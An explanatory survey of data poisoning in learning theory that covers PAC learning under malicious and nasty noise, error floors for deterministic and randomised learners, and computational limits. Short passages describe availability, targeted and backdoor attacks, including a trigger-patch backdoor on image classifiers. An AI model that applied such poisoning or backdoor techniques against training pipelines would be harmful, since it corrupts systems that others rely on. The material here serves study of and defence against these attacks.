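# Learning from poisoned training data: can a learner succeed when the teacher is malicious?

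## Learning from examples when an adversary supplies some of them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. The learner is an algorithm that takes a training set, a collection of cases with their answers, and produces a rule for answering new cases. Anyone who can add or alter training examples has some influence over that rule. Learning theorists took up the problem in 1985, when Leslie Valiant asked how much error a learner could tolerate if an adversary placed the errors as harmfully as possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was software that generated signatures for computer worms.

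*Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) describes a search engine that improves its results by studying its logs of which links each user clicked. Every user is a teacher and every click a label. Most people's clicks are informative, and some are noise. But a search-engine optimiser, who studies the ranking in order to exploit it, may discover that the engine promotes pages with many past clicks. He can then pose as a crowd of users and simulate clicks on the links he wants to promote. The engine has no list of honest users to check against. It also cannot have several people label the same item and compare their answers, because it does not decide who searches for what. Dekel and Shamir call the honest sources good teachers and the rest evil teachers, who may give any labels they like and may collude. They designed an algorithm that limits how far any one teacher can sway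 the result. Crowd workers who let a bot do their labelling want only the fee, but their worthless labels can do as much damage as hostile ones.

### What counts as learning

The usual definition of success comes from the theory of learning with honest data. In the simplest setting, every case has one of two labels, yes or no. Cases arrive independently from a fixed probability distribution, and a true rule labels them. The learner knows neither the distribution nor the rule, but assumes that the rule belongs to a given set of rules, the concept class. After seeing the training set, the learner outputs a rule, the hypothesis. The test error is the probability that the hypothesis mislabels a new case from the same distribution.

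*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a new customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller thoroughly, so the official finds out who was a smuggler. Afterwards, the official has only appearance and manner to go on. The resulting rule need not be perfect, and the accuracy parameter ε caps its test error. There is also a small chance that the training period was unusual, say because the price of smuggled goods had just dropped, and that the rule will do badly in normal times. The confidence parameter δ caps the chance of ending up with a rule whose error exceeds ε. A customs service that accepts a rule with 80% accuracy, and wants to be 98% sure of getting one from a single training period, sets ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

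Valiant introduced this criterion in 1984, and it now goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It demands that

P(test error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every true rule in the concept class and every source of cases, from a number of examples that does not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink.

The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training examples. If the data are honest and the class contains the true rule, at least one rule agrees with every example, and with enough examples any such rule is probably accurate. Call a rule bad if its test error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class holds N rules, the chance that any bad rule agrees with all m examples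 is below N·e^(−εm), which is at most δ once m reaches (1/ε)·ln(N/δ). With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, 55 observed searches are enough for a customs official choosing among 1,000 possible rules, and 89 are enough for a million rules.

When a class contains infinitely many rules, we can measure how flexibly it labels cases instead of counting its rules. The usual measure is the VC dimension (d), named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the cases are numbers on a line and the class consists of thresholds, each of which labels numbers yes below some point and no from that point on. A threshold can give a single number either label, but no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers no and the larger yes. So d = 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. Intervals, which label numbers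 yes between two points and no outside them, can label two numbers in all four ways but cannot label three numbers yes, no, yes in order, so their VC dimension is 2.

If a class can label a set of cases in every possible way, knowing the labels of half the set gives no information about the labels of the other half. A class with such sets of unlimited size is therefore not PAC-learnable. If the largest such set has finite size d, the class can be learned to within error ε from a number of honest examples roughly proportional to d/ε.

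The discussion so far assumes the realizable setting, in which some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data. Often no such rule exists, since two travellers who look and act the same may carry different things. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best rule in the class. If that rule errs on 5% of cases, the learner succeeds if its error is at most 5% plus ε. ERM still achieves this, but the number of examples it needs now grows like d/ε². The excess error is the learner's error minus that of a clean reference, such as this best rule.

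### Random mistakes and chosen ones

A single false label can defeat a learner that looks for a rule consistent with every example, because there may no longer be such a rule. Learners that respond to one example at a time are just as fragile. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* discusses a learner for rules of the form "all of these conditions must hold". The learner starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some example labeled "yes" fails to meet. One example falsely labeled "yes" can therefore remove conditions that belong to the true rule, and the learner never restores them. The chapter's remedy is to estimate from a large sample how often "yes" examples fail each condition, correct those estimates for the noise, and remove only the conditions that are failed often.

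Angluin and Laird proved that frequencies suffice if the mistakes are random. In their model each label flips independently with probability η, which must be below 1/2; at exactly 1/2 the labels would be coin tosses and carry no information. Take a rule whose true error is r. It disagrees with a noisy example in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label honest, or the rule is right and the label flipped. The rate of disagreement is therefore

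r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r.

This disagreement rate rises linearly with r, so the noise shrinks the differences between rules but doesn't change their order. At η = 0.2, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the examples, and a rule with a test error of 10% disagrees with 26%. Given enough data, the rule with the fewest disagreements is still a good one.

The learner needs more examples when some labels are wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) as a sufficient number of examples for a class of N rules in the realizable setting. For the official with 1,000 rules, that comes to about 1,600 searches at η = 0.2 and about 14,400 at η = 0.4, compared with 55 when every label is correct. The learner does not need to know η beforehand, because the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the labels approaches η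 as the data accumulate.

Suppose that chance still selects the examples, each with probability η, but an adversary decides whether to flip the label of each selected one. Diochnos presents a proof, due to Sloan, that ERM needs no more examples here than under random flips. Imagine that all the selected labels start out flipped and the adversary then restores some of them. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and at most one from any rival's, so it never helps a rival relative to the true rule. The adversary therefore gains nothing by flipping only some of the selected labels instead of all of them.

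The damage comes when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. In Diochnos's illustration, the examples are long strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the rules depend only on how many ones a string contains. Each rule gives the same label to all strings with the same number of ones, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) takes the majority label within each such group. The adversary selects groups that together make up slightly more than a share ε of all strings, and flips just over half the labels in each. ERM then mislabels every string in those groups, and its test error reaches ε, although the adversary has changed little more than ε/2 of the training set.

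Random flips at the same rate would have left a correct majority in every well-sampled group. More data would not protect the learner from the adversary, because a fixed share of a larger training set contains more false labels, and the adversary puts them all in the same group. The search-engine optimiser has the same advantage because he concentrates his clicks on the links he is promoting.

### Four questions about an adversary

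A description of a poisoning attack must include how much of the training set the adversary controls, given as a share η (the poisoning rate) or, in some work, as a number of examples. It must also include what the adversary may change, whether the adversary chooses which examples to change, what the adversary knows, and what the adversary wants.

The mildest adversary changes only labels. Dekel and Shamir's evil teachers do this: they receive cases at random and control only the labels they give them. Other adversaries can supply or alter cases but can't control the labels, which is called clean-label poisoning. NIST gives malware detection as an example. An attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine their labels. Diochnos uses the term more strictly, for attacks in which the label must be correct for the altered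 case.

In the broadest attacks, the adversary replaces whole examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines this as substituting arbitrary points for up to a fixed number of training examples, which includes label-only and clean-label attacks as special cases. Replacement helps the adversary in two ways, because it adds a false example and removes an honest one.

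Two classic models let the adversary replace whole examples, but they differ in how those examples are chosen. Under malicious noise, each example has probability η of being given to the adversary to replace. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole clean training set and then chooses which fraction η of it to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats both as forms of adversarial noise. Diochnos uses "noise" only for models in which the examples are chosen at random and classes nasty noise as poisoning, while NIST applies "poisoning" to any attack during training. The same model can therefore appear under either name.

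More practical surveys tend to omit this distinction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal, knowledge, and control over labels, and by the kind of training under attack, but has no separate category for who picks the examples. This may be because real-world attackers who plant data usually pick the examples themselves.

Knowledge is harder to pin down, since an adversary may know some things and not others:

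- **The clean data.** Under malicious noise the adversary has seen only the examples drawn so far, whereas under nasty noise it has seen them all. Dekel and Shamir assume that evil teachers do not know which cases the good teachers received, and part of their analysis depends on it.
- **The algorithm.** In a white-box attack the adversary knows the training data and the learner's design in full. In a black-box attack it knows little or nothing, and NIST lists a range of grey-box attacks in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical; the reason to study white-box ones is to find out how a system fares in the worst case.
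- **The coin tosses.** A randomised hypothesis may toss a coin before it answers. Blanc and colleagues note that such hypotheses can achieve a lower error than the best deterministic ones under adversarial noise. An adversary who could foresee the tosses would in effect face a deterministic learner again.
- **The test case.** Someone who knows which future case matters can spend the entire budget on it.

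### What the adversary wants, and what it means to succeed

The adversary's most general aim is to make the hypothesis unreliable overall, which security researchers call an availability attack. In a 2008 study that NIST cites, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained many words from legitimate mail, which made the filter block more legitimate mail. Success against this attack is defined as in PAC learning, with one amendment. Whatever the adversary does, the test error must, with probability at least 1 − δ, stay within ε of a stated floor, which may depend on η. The test cases are clean, because a hypothesis that fits the poisoned training set perfectly may have learned the poison. NIST observes that operators can usually detect such attacks by monitoring ordinary performance figures, but this requires test data that the adversary has not tampered with.

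In targeted poisoning, the adversary cares about only one case or a handful. It may want a filter to pass one particular message while everything else works normally. A low test error doesn't rule out a successful attack, because a hypothesis that is wrong on one case in 10,000 has an error of only 0.01%, and that case may be the one the adversary chose. The learner succeeds if it answers the chosen case correctly, or at least as it would have without the poison. This is a much stronger requirement than low overall error, because keeping every answer unchanged also keeps the overall error unchanged, but a bound on the overall error doesn't protect any particular case. Some attacks fall in between and target a subpopulation, meaning all the cases that share certain features. NIST reports an impossibility result for defences against these attacks.

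A backdoor is a behaviour that the learner acquires from poisoned examples and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The first published backdoor attack, by Gu and colleagues in 2017, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attackers chose. The trained classifier then assigned other images with the patch to that class. The adversary must also be able to put the trigger in an input at test time, but does not need to know in advance which input. To succeed against a backdoor, the learner must answer inputs that contain the trigger as it would have after clean training. Test error on ordinary inputs does not measure this, because those inputs do not contain the trigger.

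## The smallest error a learner can guarantee when a fixed share of examples is corrupted

Theorists now know the most that an adversary can raise a learner's overall test error by corrupting a given share of the training set. Each of the classic noise models has a floor, an error that no learner can be sure of beating, however many examples it sees. The basic argument is the same for all of them. The adversary makes different possible rules produce the same training data, so the learner can't tell which one is true. The floor depends on the corrupted share η, whether the adversary picks the examples it replaces, whether the hypothesis may be randomized, and what the learner knows about how often each case occurs.

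### Malicious noise

In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, an adversary controls each example with probability η, and the learner is not told which examples the adversary controls.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. The adversary stands for ordinary faults as well as hostile people, because broken transmission equipment can garble data in ways no convenient statistical model describes. Valiant had suggested that learning might be feasible only when such errors are rare, and Kearns and Li proved a version of this.

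Suppose the concept class contains two rules, A and B, that agree on most cases, but in one region A labels every case yes and B labels every case no. A new case falls in that region with probability p.

If A is true, honest examples from the region carry the label yes and make up a share (1 − η)p of the training set. The adversary spends its whole share η on examples from the region with the label no. If B is true, the honest examples there say no, and the adversary adds examples that say yes. The two situations produce the same mixture of examples when

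(1 − η)p = η, that is, when p = η/(1 − η).

For η = 10%, p is 1/9, or 11.1%. Out of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are honest, and about 100 of those fall in the disputed region. The adversary's 100 or so examples fall there too, with the opposite label. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees about 100 yes labels and 100 no labels in the region, and the other 800 examples fit both rules equally well. A larger training set would have the same proportions.

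The learner's error depends on what the region contains. If it contains many different cases, the learner can answer yes on half of them, measured by probability, and no on the rest, and its error will be p/2 whichever rule is true. A deterministic hypothesis can't do this if the region is a single common case, which theorists call a heavy point, because it must give that case the same answer every time. A search engine might face a heavy point if a ninth of its traffic came from a single query and it had to decide whether a certain link answers that query. Yes is wrong if B is true, and no is wrong if A is true, so the hypothesis has an error of at least p under one of the two rules. No learner with a deterministic hypothesis can therefore guarantee an error below η/(1 − η).

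Kearns and Li state the same result as a limit on the poisoning rate. A learner that must achieve a test error below r can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below r/(1 + r). For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9.1%. The limit applies to any class containing two rules that give all four combinations of yes and no answers across some four cases, which is true of nearly every class of interest. Random label flips are far less harmful, since Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy at any flip rate below 1/2.

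ERM comes close to this floor for every class of finite VC dimension. Suppose the training set has m examples, about ηm of them from the adversary. The true rule agrees with all the honest examples, so it disagrees with at most about ηm examples, and the rule ERM picks disagrees with no more than the true rule does. If ERM's rule has test error r, it disagrees with about r(1 − η)m honest examples. So r(1 − η)m ≤ ηm, which gives r ≤ η/(1 − η). This requires each rule's error on the honest examples to be close to its test error, for all rules at once, which a finite VC dimension ensures once the training set is large enough.

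Kearns and Li's own theorem for finite classes has a looser guarantee but gives explicit numbers. It assumes that η is below r/4 and that the learner finds a rule that disagrees with at most a share r/2 of the examples. The true rule should disagree with less than r/4 of them, and a rule whose test error is r or more should disagree with at least 3r/4, so a threshold of r/2 separates the two. With N rules in the class, (24/r)·ln(2N/δ) examples are enough. A customs official with 1,000 possible rules needed 55 honest searches to reach 80% accuracy. By this formula the official needs about 1,400 examples of smugglers and as many of innocent travellers if an adversary controls just under 5% of them. (Kearns and Li let the learner draw yes cases and no cases separately, and measure its error on each.)

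Their results also show how much a learner loses if it sees only one kind of example. Suppose a class contains, for each of t cases, a rule that labels that case no and the others yes. A learner that draws only yes cases should never see the one that the true rule labels no. But if the adversary supplies that case as often as each of the others occurs, the learner can't tell which of the t cases it is. The adversary only has to match the frequency of one rare case, so it can corrupt far fewer examples. The tolerable rate falls below r/(t − 1), at least for learners that must succeed with high confidence. For rules of the form "all of these conditions must hold" over 101 yes-or-no attributes, and a target error of 10%, a poisoning rate of 0.1% is already too high. For a learner that sees both kinds of example, the limit r/(1 + r) does not shrink as the class grows.

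### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced a stronger adversary that sees all m honest examples before choosing which ones to replace. It also knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm. Its only constraint is that the number of examples it replaces must follow a binomial distribution with parameters m and η, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η.

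The lower bound again comes from two rules that disagree only on a single point of probability p. The adversary independently flips the label of each example of that point with probability 1/2, so both labels are equally likely there whichever rule is true. Each training example has probability p/2 of being flipped, so the adversary stays within its budget if p = 2η. A deterministic hypothesis must give the point one label, which is wrong under one of the two rules and gives the hypothesis an error of 2η.

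At η = 10%, the heavy point accounts for 200 of 1,000 examples, and the adversary flips the labels of 100 of them. The error is 20%, compared with 11.1% under malicious noise, where the adversary can only add false labels and can't remove honest ones.

ERM also comes close to this lower bound. The true rule disagrees with at most ηm examples in the corrupted training set, so the rule that ERM picks also disagrees with at most ηm. On the original, honest training set, ERM's rule is wrong on at most ηm of the examples the adversary left in place and, at worst, on all ηm that the adversary removed, for a total of 2ηm. Bshouty and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, a number of examples polynomial in the usual quantities is enough to reach any error above 2η.

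### Hypotheses that toss coins

Both floors assume that the hypothesis always gives the heavy point the same label. If a fair coin toss determines the label each time the point appears, the hypothesis is wrong there half the time, whichever rule is true. In the examples above, its error at η = 10% would be 5.6% under malicious noise and 10% under nasty noise.

This calculation assumes that the learner knows the two candidate rules. In practice, a class may contain many rules that fit the data about equally well, and the regions where they disagree may overlap. The learner then needs one hypothesis that is close to all of them.

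In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that under malicious noise, even a randomized learner cannot guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η), where η is the share of corrupted examples. They could approach this limit only with a training set larger than the number of possible cases, which lets the learner treat each case separately. With a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), or 9.5% at η = 10%, but their method required solving a difficult combinatorial problem. They asked whether a learner could reach the limit with a reasonable number of examples, and Blanc (2026) proved that it can in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*.

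Blanc also determined the best achievable error under nasty noise, which was previously known only to lie between η and 2η. This error depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of cases, meaning how often each one occurs before any tampering. Blanc also considers a version in which the adversary can change only labels.

| Noise model | Floor, deterministic hypothesis | At η = 10% | Floor, coin-tossing hypothesis | At η = 10% |
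|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

The deterministic floors are higher only because of heavy points. Without them, the learner can toss the coin once for each possible case and reuse the result whenever that case appears. Lucky and unlucky tosses nearly cancel out over many rare cases, so this deterministic hypothesis does about as well as the coin-tossing one. The lower floors are therefore the relevant ones for a classifier of photographs or long documents, where the same input hardly ever recurs. A search engine with a few very popular queries does have heavy points. Blanc considers them a minor obstacle in practice, since a learner can memorise the right label for a case that comes up all the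 time. But the learner would have to get that label from a source the adversary can't corrupt, because in the floor argument the training labels at the heavy point are evenly split.

Coin-tossing hypotheses also remain useful at higher poisoning rates than deterministic ones. Tossing a fair coin for every case gives an error of 50%. The deterministic floor rises above 50% once η exceeds 1/3 under malicious noise and 1/4 under nasty noise. The coin-tossing floor reaches 50% only at η = 1/2 under malicious noise and, if the distribution is unknown, at η = 1/3 under nasty noise.

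In practice, a randomized hypothesis gives probabilities, as a weather forecast does. It would give 50% for the disputed case, which the user could take as a reason to check.

### Blanc's proof for malicious noise

Blanc writes the labels yes and no as +1 and −1. The hypothesis assigns each case x a number h(x) between −1 and 1 and answers yes with probability (1 + h(x))/2. It always answers yes if h(x) = 1 and is equally likely to answer yes or no if h(x) = 0.

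The learner doesn't know which examples are honest. But if a candidate rule c is the true rule, then every example that contradicts c must come from the adversary. Blanc uses this to define a loss for h against each candidate c. An example with case x and label y contributes

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c agrees with the label, this expression equals four times the probability that h gives the wrong label. If c disagrees, it equals −2 regardless of h. The loss against c is the average of this expression over the training set.

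Suppose the learner finds an h whose loss is zero or less against every candidate, and therefore against the true rule. Let e be the error rate of h on the honest examples. These make up a share 1 − η of the training set and contribute 4(1 − η)e to the loss. The adversary's examples can lower the loss by at most 2η. So 4(1 − η)e − 2η ≤ 0, which gives

e ≤ ½ · η/(1 − η).

This is the coin-tossing floor, and the learner reaches it without ever working out which examples were honest.

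It remains to show that such an h exists. Blanc treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a hypothesis and an opponent chooses a candidate rule. The loss is linear in h, so a mixture of hypotheses has the weighted average of their losses. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, neither player in such a game gains an advantage from moving second if both may mix their choices at random. The learner can therefore let the opponent announce a weighted collection of candidate rules first. If the learner can always answer with a hypothesis whose average loss is zero or less, then some single mixture of hypotheses has a loss of zero or less against every candidate.

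Let the opponent's candidates vote on a case, with a share q (by weight) voting yes, and let P be the probability that the hypothesis answers yes. If the label in the training set is yes, a share q of the candidates agree with it, and the average loss is 4q(1 − P) − 2(1 − q). If the label is no, the average loss is 4(1 − q)P − 2q. Both are zero or less exactly when

1 − (1 − q)/(2q) ≤ P ≤ q/(2(1 − q)).

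If 60% of the candidates vote yes, the hypothesis must output yes with a probability between 66.7% and 75%. Following one candidate drawn at random would make that probability 60%, which is too low, and always following the majority would raise it to 100%, above the allowed range.

Blanc's hypothesis lies between these two. With probability 16/19, it draws seven candidates at random, according to their weights, and gives the majority answer. Otherwise it draws one candidate and gives that candidate's answer. When 60% of the candidates favour yes, it answers yes about 69% of the time. Seven is the smallest number of draws that works for every vote, because when the vote is nearly even, P, the probability of answering yes, must be about twice as far from 50% as the vote is. Taking the majority of five draws would put P only 1.875 times as far from 50%, while taking the majority of seven puts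 it 2.19 times as far, which the occasional single draw reduces to 2.

Using only seven rules keeps down the number of examples needed, because the VC dimension of seven-rule majorities is at most a constant multiple of d. Good performance on the training set therefore carries over to new cases about as easily as it does for single rules. To come within ε of the floor, 0.5 times η/(1 − η), the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε², as ERM does on clean data in the agnostic setting. To come within ε of 0.51 times η/(1 − η), it needs only roughly d/ε examples.

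The minimax argument proves that a good hypothesis exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Blanc's algorithm starts with a collection containing a single rule, so the seven-rule hypothesis built from it is at first just that rule. It then finds the candidate against which this hypothesis has the highest loss, adds that candidate to the collection with a certain weight, and repeats. Finding the worst candidate amounts to ERM with weighted examples. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. Blanc first had a more complicated proof of this, and simplified it after ChatGPT-5 suggested a connection to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. The number of rounds is small, but for some classes a single round of ERM may take impractically long.

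### Why the learner has to leave the concept class

A majority vote of seven rules may not be a rule in the concept class. Restricting learners with deterministic hypotheses to rules in the class doesn't raise the error they can guarantee, since ERM always picks a rule from it. For coin-tossing hypotheses, the corresponding restriction would be to draw one rule from the class at random and follow it. Blanc proves that no learner restricted in this way can reach the lower error floors, however much data it has.

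The proof uses a simple class of rules with VC dimension 1. With ten cases, the class has ten rules, each of which labels one case yes and the other nine no. Suppose η = 10% and the learner sees all ten cases equally often, always labeled no. Any of the ten rules could be the true one, because the case it labels yes may never occur naturally. The adversary would then have supplied every example of that case, with a false label, and the examples of the other nine cases would be genuine.

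Every rule in the class labels some case yes. If a hypothesis draws one of the ten rules at random, it draws the true rule one time in ten and makes no errors. The other nine times it wrongly labels yes one naturally occurring case, which has probability 1/9. Its error is therefore 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%, above the 5.6% floor for coin-tossing hypotheses. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at least one rule will still have a weight of 10% or less, and that rule may be the true one. A majority vote of seven different rules from the class would make no errors here, because no case gets more than one yes vote and so the majority labels every case no.

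### Removing examples that the learner needs

Blanc's algorithm guarantees an error of 3η/2 + ε under nasty noise without modification. The calculation for malicious noise still applies to the examples the adversary left alone, so the ones the hypothesis misclassifies make up at most η/2 of the training set. In the worst case, it also misclassifies every example the adversary removed, which adds η to the error.

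No learner can do better if it doesn't know the distribution. Blanc proves this with an adversary who hides one case by removing almost all of its examples. Suppose two common cases each make up 10% of the honest data, and 800 rare cases make up the other 80%. The class can label these cases in every possible way, so the label of one gives no information about another. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the adversary replaces all 100 or so examples of the second common case. Nearly all the replacements are mislabeled examples of the first common case, and one is a mislabeled example of the second.

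The learner sees about 200 examples of the first case, evenly split between yes and no, and about 800 cases that each appear about once. It can do no better than guess at random on the first case, which adds 5% to its error. The second case now looks like any of the rare ones, nearly all of which have correct labels, so the learner does best to trust those labels. It therefore gets the second case wrong, which adds the full 10%. The total is 15%, and more data doesn't reduce it because the adversary can keep the same proportions. The exact bound is 3η/2 minus a term that shrinks as the number of cases grows. The two models differ in another way for learners that must also run fast. Blanc and colleagues showed how to turn an efficient learner for malicious noise into one that withstands nasty noise at half the rate.

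A learner that knows the distribution would expect about 100 examples of the second case and detect that almost all are missing. It could then toss a coin for both common cases, and its error would be 5% + 5% = 10%, or η.

Blanc turns this observation into a general method. For each candidate rule c, the learner works out how much tampering there must have been if c is the true rule. It picks a set F of cases and calculates

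(share of training examples that contradict c or fall in F) − (true probability of F).

If c is true and nobody has tampered with the data, the result is close to zero, because no example contradicts c and F appears about as often as it should. Each replacement can raise the result by at most 1/m, so the result is a lower bound, up to chance variation, on the share of examples the adversary replaced. In the example above, if F contains only the first case, it makes up 20% of the training set but 10% of the true distribution, so the adversary must have replaced at least 10% of the examples.

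The learner takes the largest such result over a limited family of sets, which Blanc allows to include cases partially. The family has to be limited because, with enough sets to choose from, the learner would always find one that was overrepresented in the sample by chance. The learner then outputs a hypothesis whose rate of disagreement with each candidate c exceeds the bound for c by at most a small margin. Blanc uses the minimax theorem again to prove that such a hypothesis exists. The bound for the true rule can't be much higher than η, because the adversary replaced at most about that share of the examples, so the test error is at most η + ε.

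A learner can manage without a complete description of the distribution if it has a clean sample of roughly d/ε⁴ unlabelled cases and about d/ε² labelled examples that the adversary may have corrupted. Researchers usually add unlabelled data because they cost less than labelled data. Here the unlabelled data also reduce the error that the learner has to accept, from 15% to 10% at η = 10%, which no number of additional corrupted examples could do. An organisation could record the cases it encounters without paying anyone to label them, but it would have to keep the adversary from inserting cases into the record. Blanc leaves open whether a learner can reach an error of η by running ERM a modest number of times, as it can for the other error floors.

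### An adversary who changes only labels

The adversary in the argument for the 2η floor only flipped labels, so the floor for deterministic hypotheses is still 2η when the adversary can change nothing else. Coin-tossing hypotheses can reach η against this adversary even if the distribution is unknown, because the adversary can't hide a case by removing its examples.

If c is the true rule, the labels that contradict c are the ones the adversary flipped. The learner therefore looks for a hypothesis that disagrees with each candidate rule no more often than the labels do. Its error against the true rule is then at most η. Blanc shows that in a closely related model, where the adversary must choose its flips in advance, this requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from algorithmic fairness research. A predictor is multiaccurate if its errors are uncorrelated with every function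 in a given set. If those functions pick out protected groups, the predictions must be right on average for each group. Blanc's learner for this model takes majorities of about 1/ε² rules instead of seven, and needs roughly d/ε⁴ examples.

The floor of 2η applies when the test labels are correct, which is the case that matters to a learner with poisoned training data. When the test labels are as corrupted as the training labels, ERM achieves an error of about η, because the true rule disagrees with only a share η of the test labels.

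No single algorithm achieves the smallest possible error under both malicious noise and label-only noise. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training examples show the same case, with 200 labeled yes and 100 labeled no, and that the other 700 are not in dispute. Under malicious noise at η = 10%, the adversary may have added the 100 examples labeled no. The case then makes up 200 of the 900 honest examples, or 22.2%, and its true label is yes. To keep its error within 5.6%, the hypothesis must answer yes to this case at least 75% of the time. But if an adversary with η = 20% can change only labels, it may have flipped the 200 yes labels. The case then makes up 30% of the examples, and its true label is no. To keep its error within 20%, the hypothesis must answer yes at most 66.7% of the time, so it cannot meet both requirements.

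Achieving the lowest possible error therefore requires knowing the type of adversary. When the type is unknown, Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise is a reasonable choice because it also guarantees an error of at most 3η/2 + ε against an adversary who changes only labels, while ERM can guarantee only about 2η against that adversary.

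## What can be learned from corrupted examples in feasible computing time

The error floors describe what a learner can achieve with unlimited computing time. ERM reaches the floors for deterministic hypotheses, but it has to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and for many common classes nobody knows a fast way to do that. One such class is rules of the form "all of these conditions must hold" over 100 yes-or-no attributes. A rule can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^100 rules (about 5 × 10^47). With honest data, the learner can strike out conditions one at a time instead of searching through all the rules, but a few false examples can make it strike out conditions that belong in the correct rule.

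Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, which here means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes n and of 1/ε. Most results on efficient learning limit the total test error to ε, as PAC learning does with honest data, and determine how large a poisoning rate η an efficient learner can tolerate.

Some classes can be learned efficiently from corrupted examples. If the true rule depends only on how many attributes are present, the learner can count the yes and no labels for each number of attributes and predict the majority label. Kearns and Li proved that this method tolerates a corruption rate of order ε, the best possible up to a constant factor.

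### Conjunctions and the set cover problem

Kearns and Li found a link between learning conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once, and a well-known hard problem called set cover. The task in set cover is to find the cheapest way to cover a list of items with sets from a given collection, such as the cheapest group of ambulance stations that together reach every district of a city. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. A greedy method, which keeps adding the station with the lowest cost per newly reached district, finds a cover that costs at most about ln(m) times the minimum for m districts. For 1,000 districts, the guarantee is a factor of about 7.5. No better method was known when Kearns and Li wrote.

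They showed how to turn any set cover problem into a learning problem with poisoned data. Each station becomes a condition, so a group of stations corresponds to the conjunction of their conditions. The training set has two kinds of example:

- For each district there is a "no" example, in which the conditions of the stations that reach the district fail and all others hold. A conjunction correctly answers no if its group includes a station that reaches the district. A conjunction that gets all these examples right therefore covers the whole city.
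- For each station there is a "yes" example, in which only that station's condition fails. It appears with a frequency proportional to the station's cost. A conjunction contradicts it if its group includes the station, so the share of "yes" examples that a conjunction contradicts is proportional to the cost of its group.

Suppose the true rule is the conjunction for the cheapest cover. The adversary must then have supplied the "yes" examples that contradict it, and their share is η. A learner that tolerates η = ε/r must return a conjunction with an error below ε, and Kearns and Li proved that the corresponding cover costs at most 2r times the minimum. An efficient learner that tolerated η = ε/2 would therefore find covers that cost at most four times the minimum for a city of any size, which is far better than the greedy method does for large cities.

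The argument applies to learners whose hypothesis is a conjunction. Kearns and Li generalised it to any class of rules, provided the learner must output a rule from that class. In such cases, tolerating a poisoning rate of ε/r is equivalent, up to constant factors, to finding a rule with at most r times the smallest possible number of disagreements with the examples. Any good approximation method for minimising disagreements therefore gives a learning algorithm. For example, Kearns and Li adapted the greedy method to learn conjunctions with few conditions. The poisoning rate it tolerates depends mainly on the number of conditions in the true rule and only weakly on the total number of attributes.

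### Rerunning an ordinary learner

Any efficient learner for honest data can tolerate a little malicious noise if it is run enough times. Suppose it needs m examples. If the noise rate η is far below 1/m, a batch of m examples will probably contain no poison. Kearns and Li noticed that η can be as high as (ln m)/m, because about one batch in m is then still clean. Their method runs the learner on many batches and keeps the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples in a further sample. That sample contains poison too, but if η is below ε/8, the poison can't hide the difference between a good hypothesis and a bad one.

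For m = 1,000, the tolerated rate is 0.69%. If the learner succeeds on half of the clean batches, about 8,000 batches, which total eight million examples, give it a 98% chance of producing at least one good hypothesis. A learner for a class with VC dimension d needs roughly d/ε honest examples, so the conversion tolerates a rate of about (ε/d)·ln(d/ε). The conversion works for any distribution of cases, but the tolerated rate falls as d grows.

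### How a few points can drag a linear boundary

Most work on efficient learning from poisoned data concerns linear classifiers, also called halfspaces. A linear classifier multiplies each of n numerical attributes by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. A spam filter that gives points for suspicious words works like this. Each example is a point in n-dimensional space, and the boundary between yes and no is a flat surface, which is a line when n = 2. Finding a boundary that fits honest data perfectly is computationally easy, but when some labels are wrong, finding the boundary that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard.

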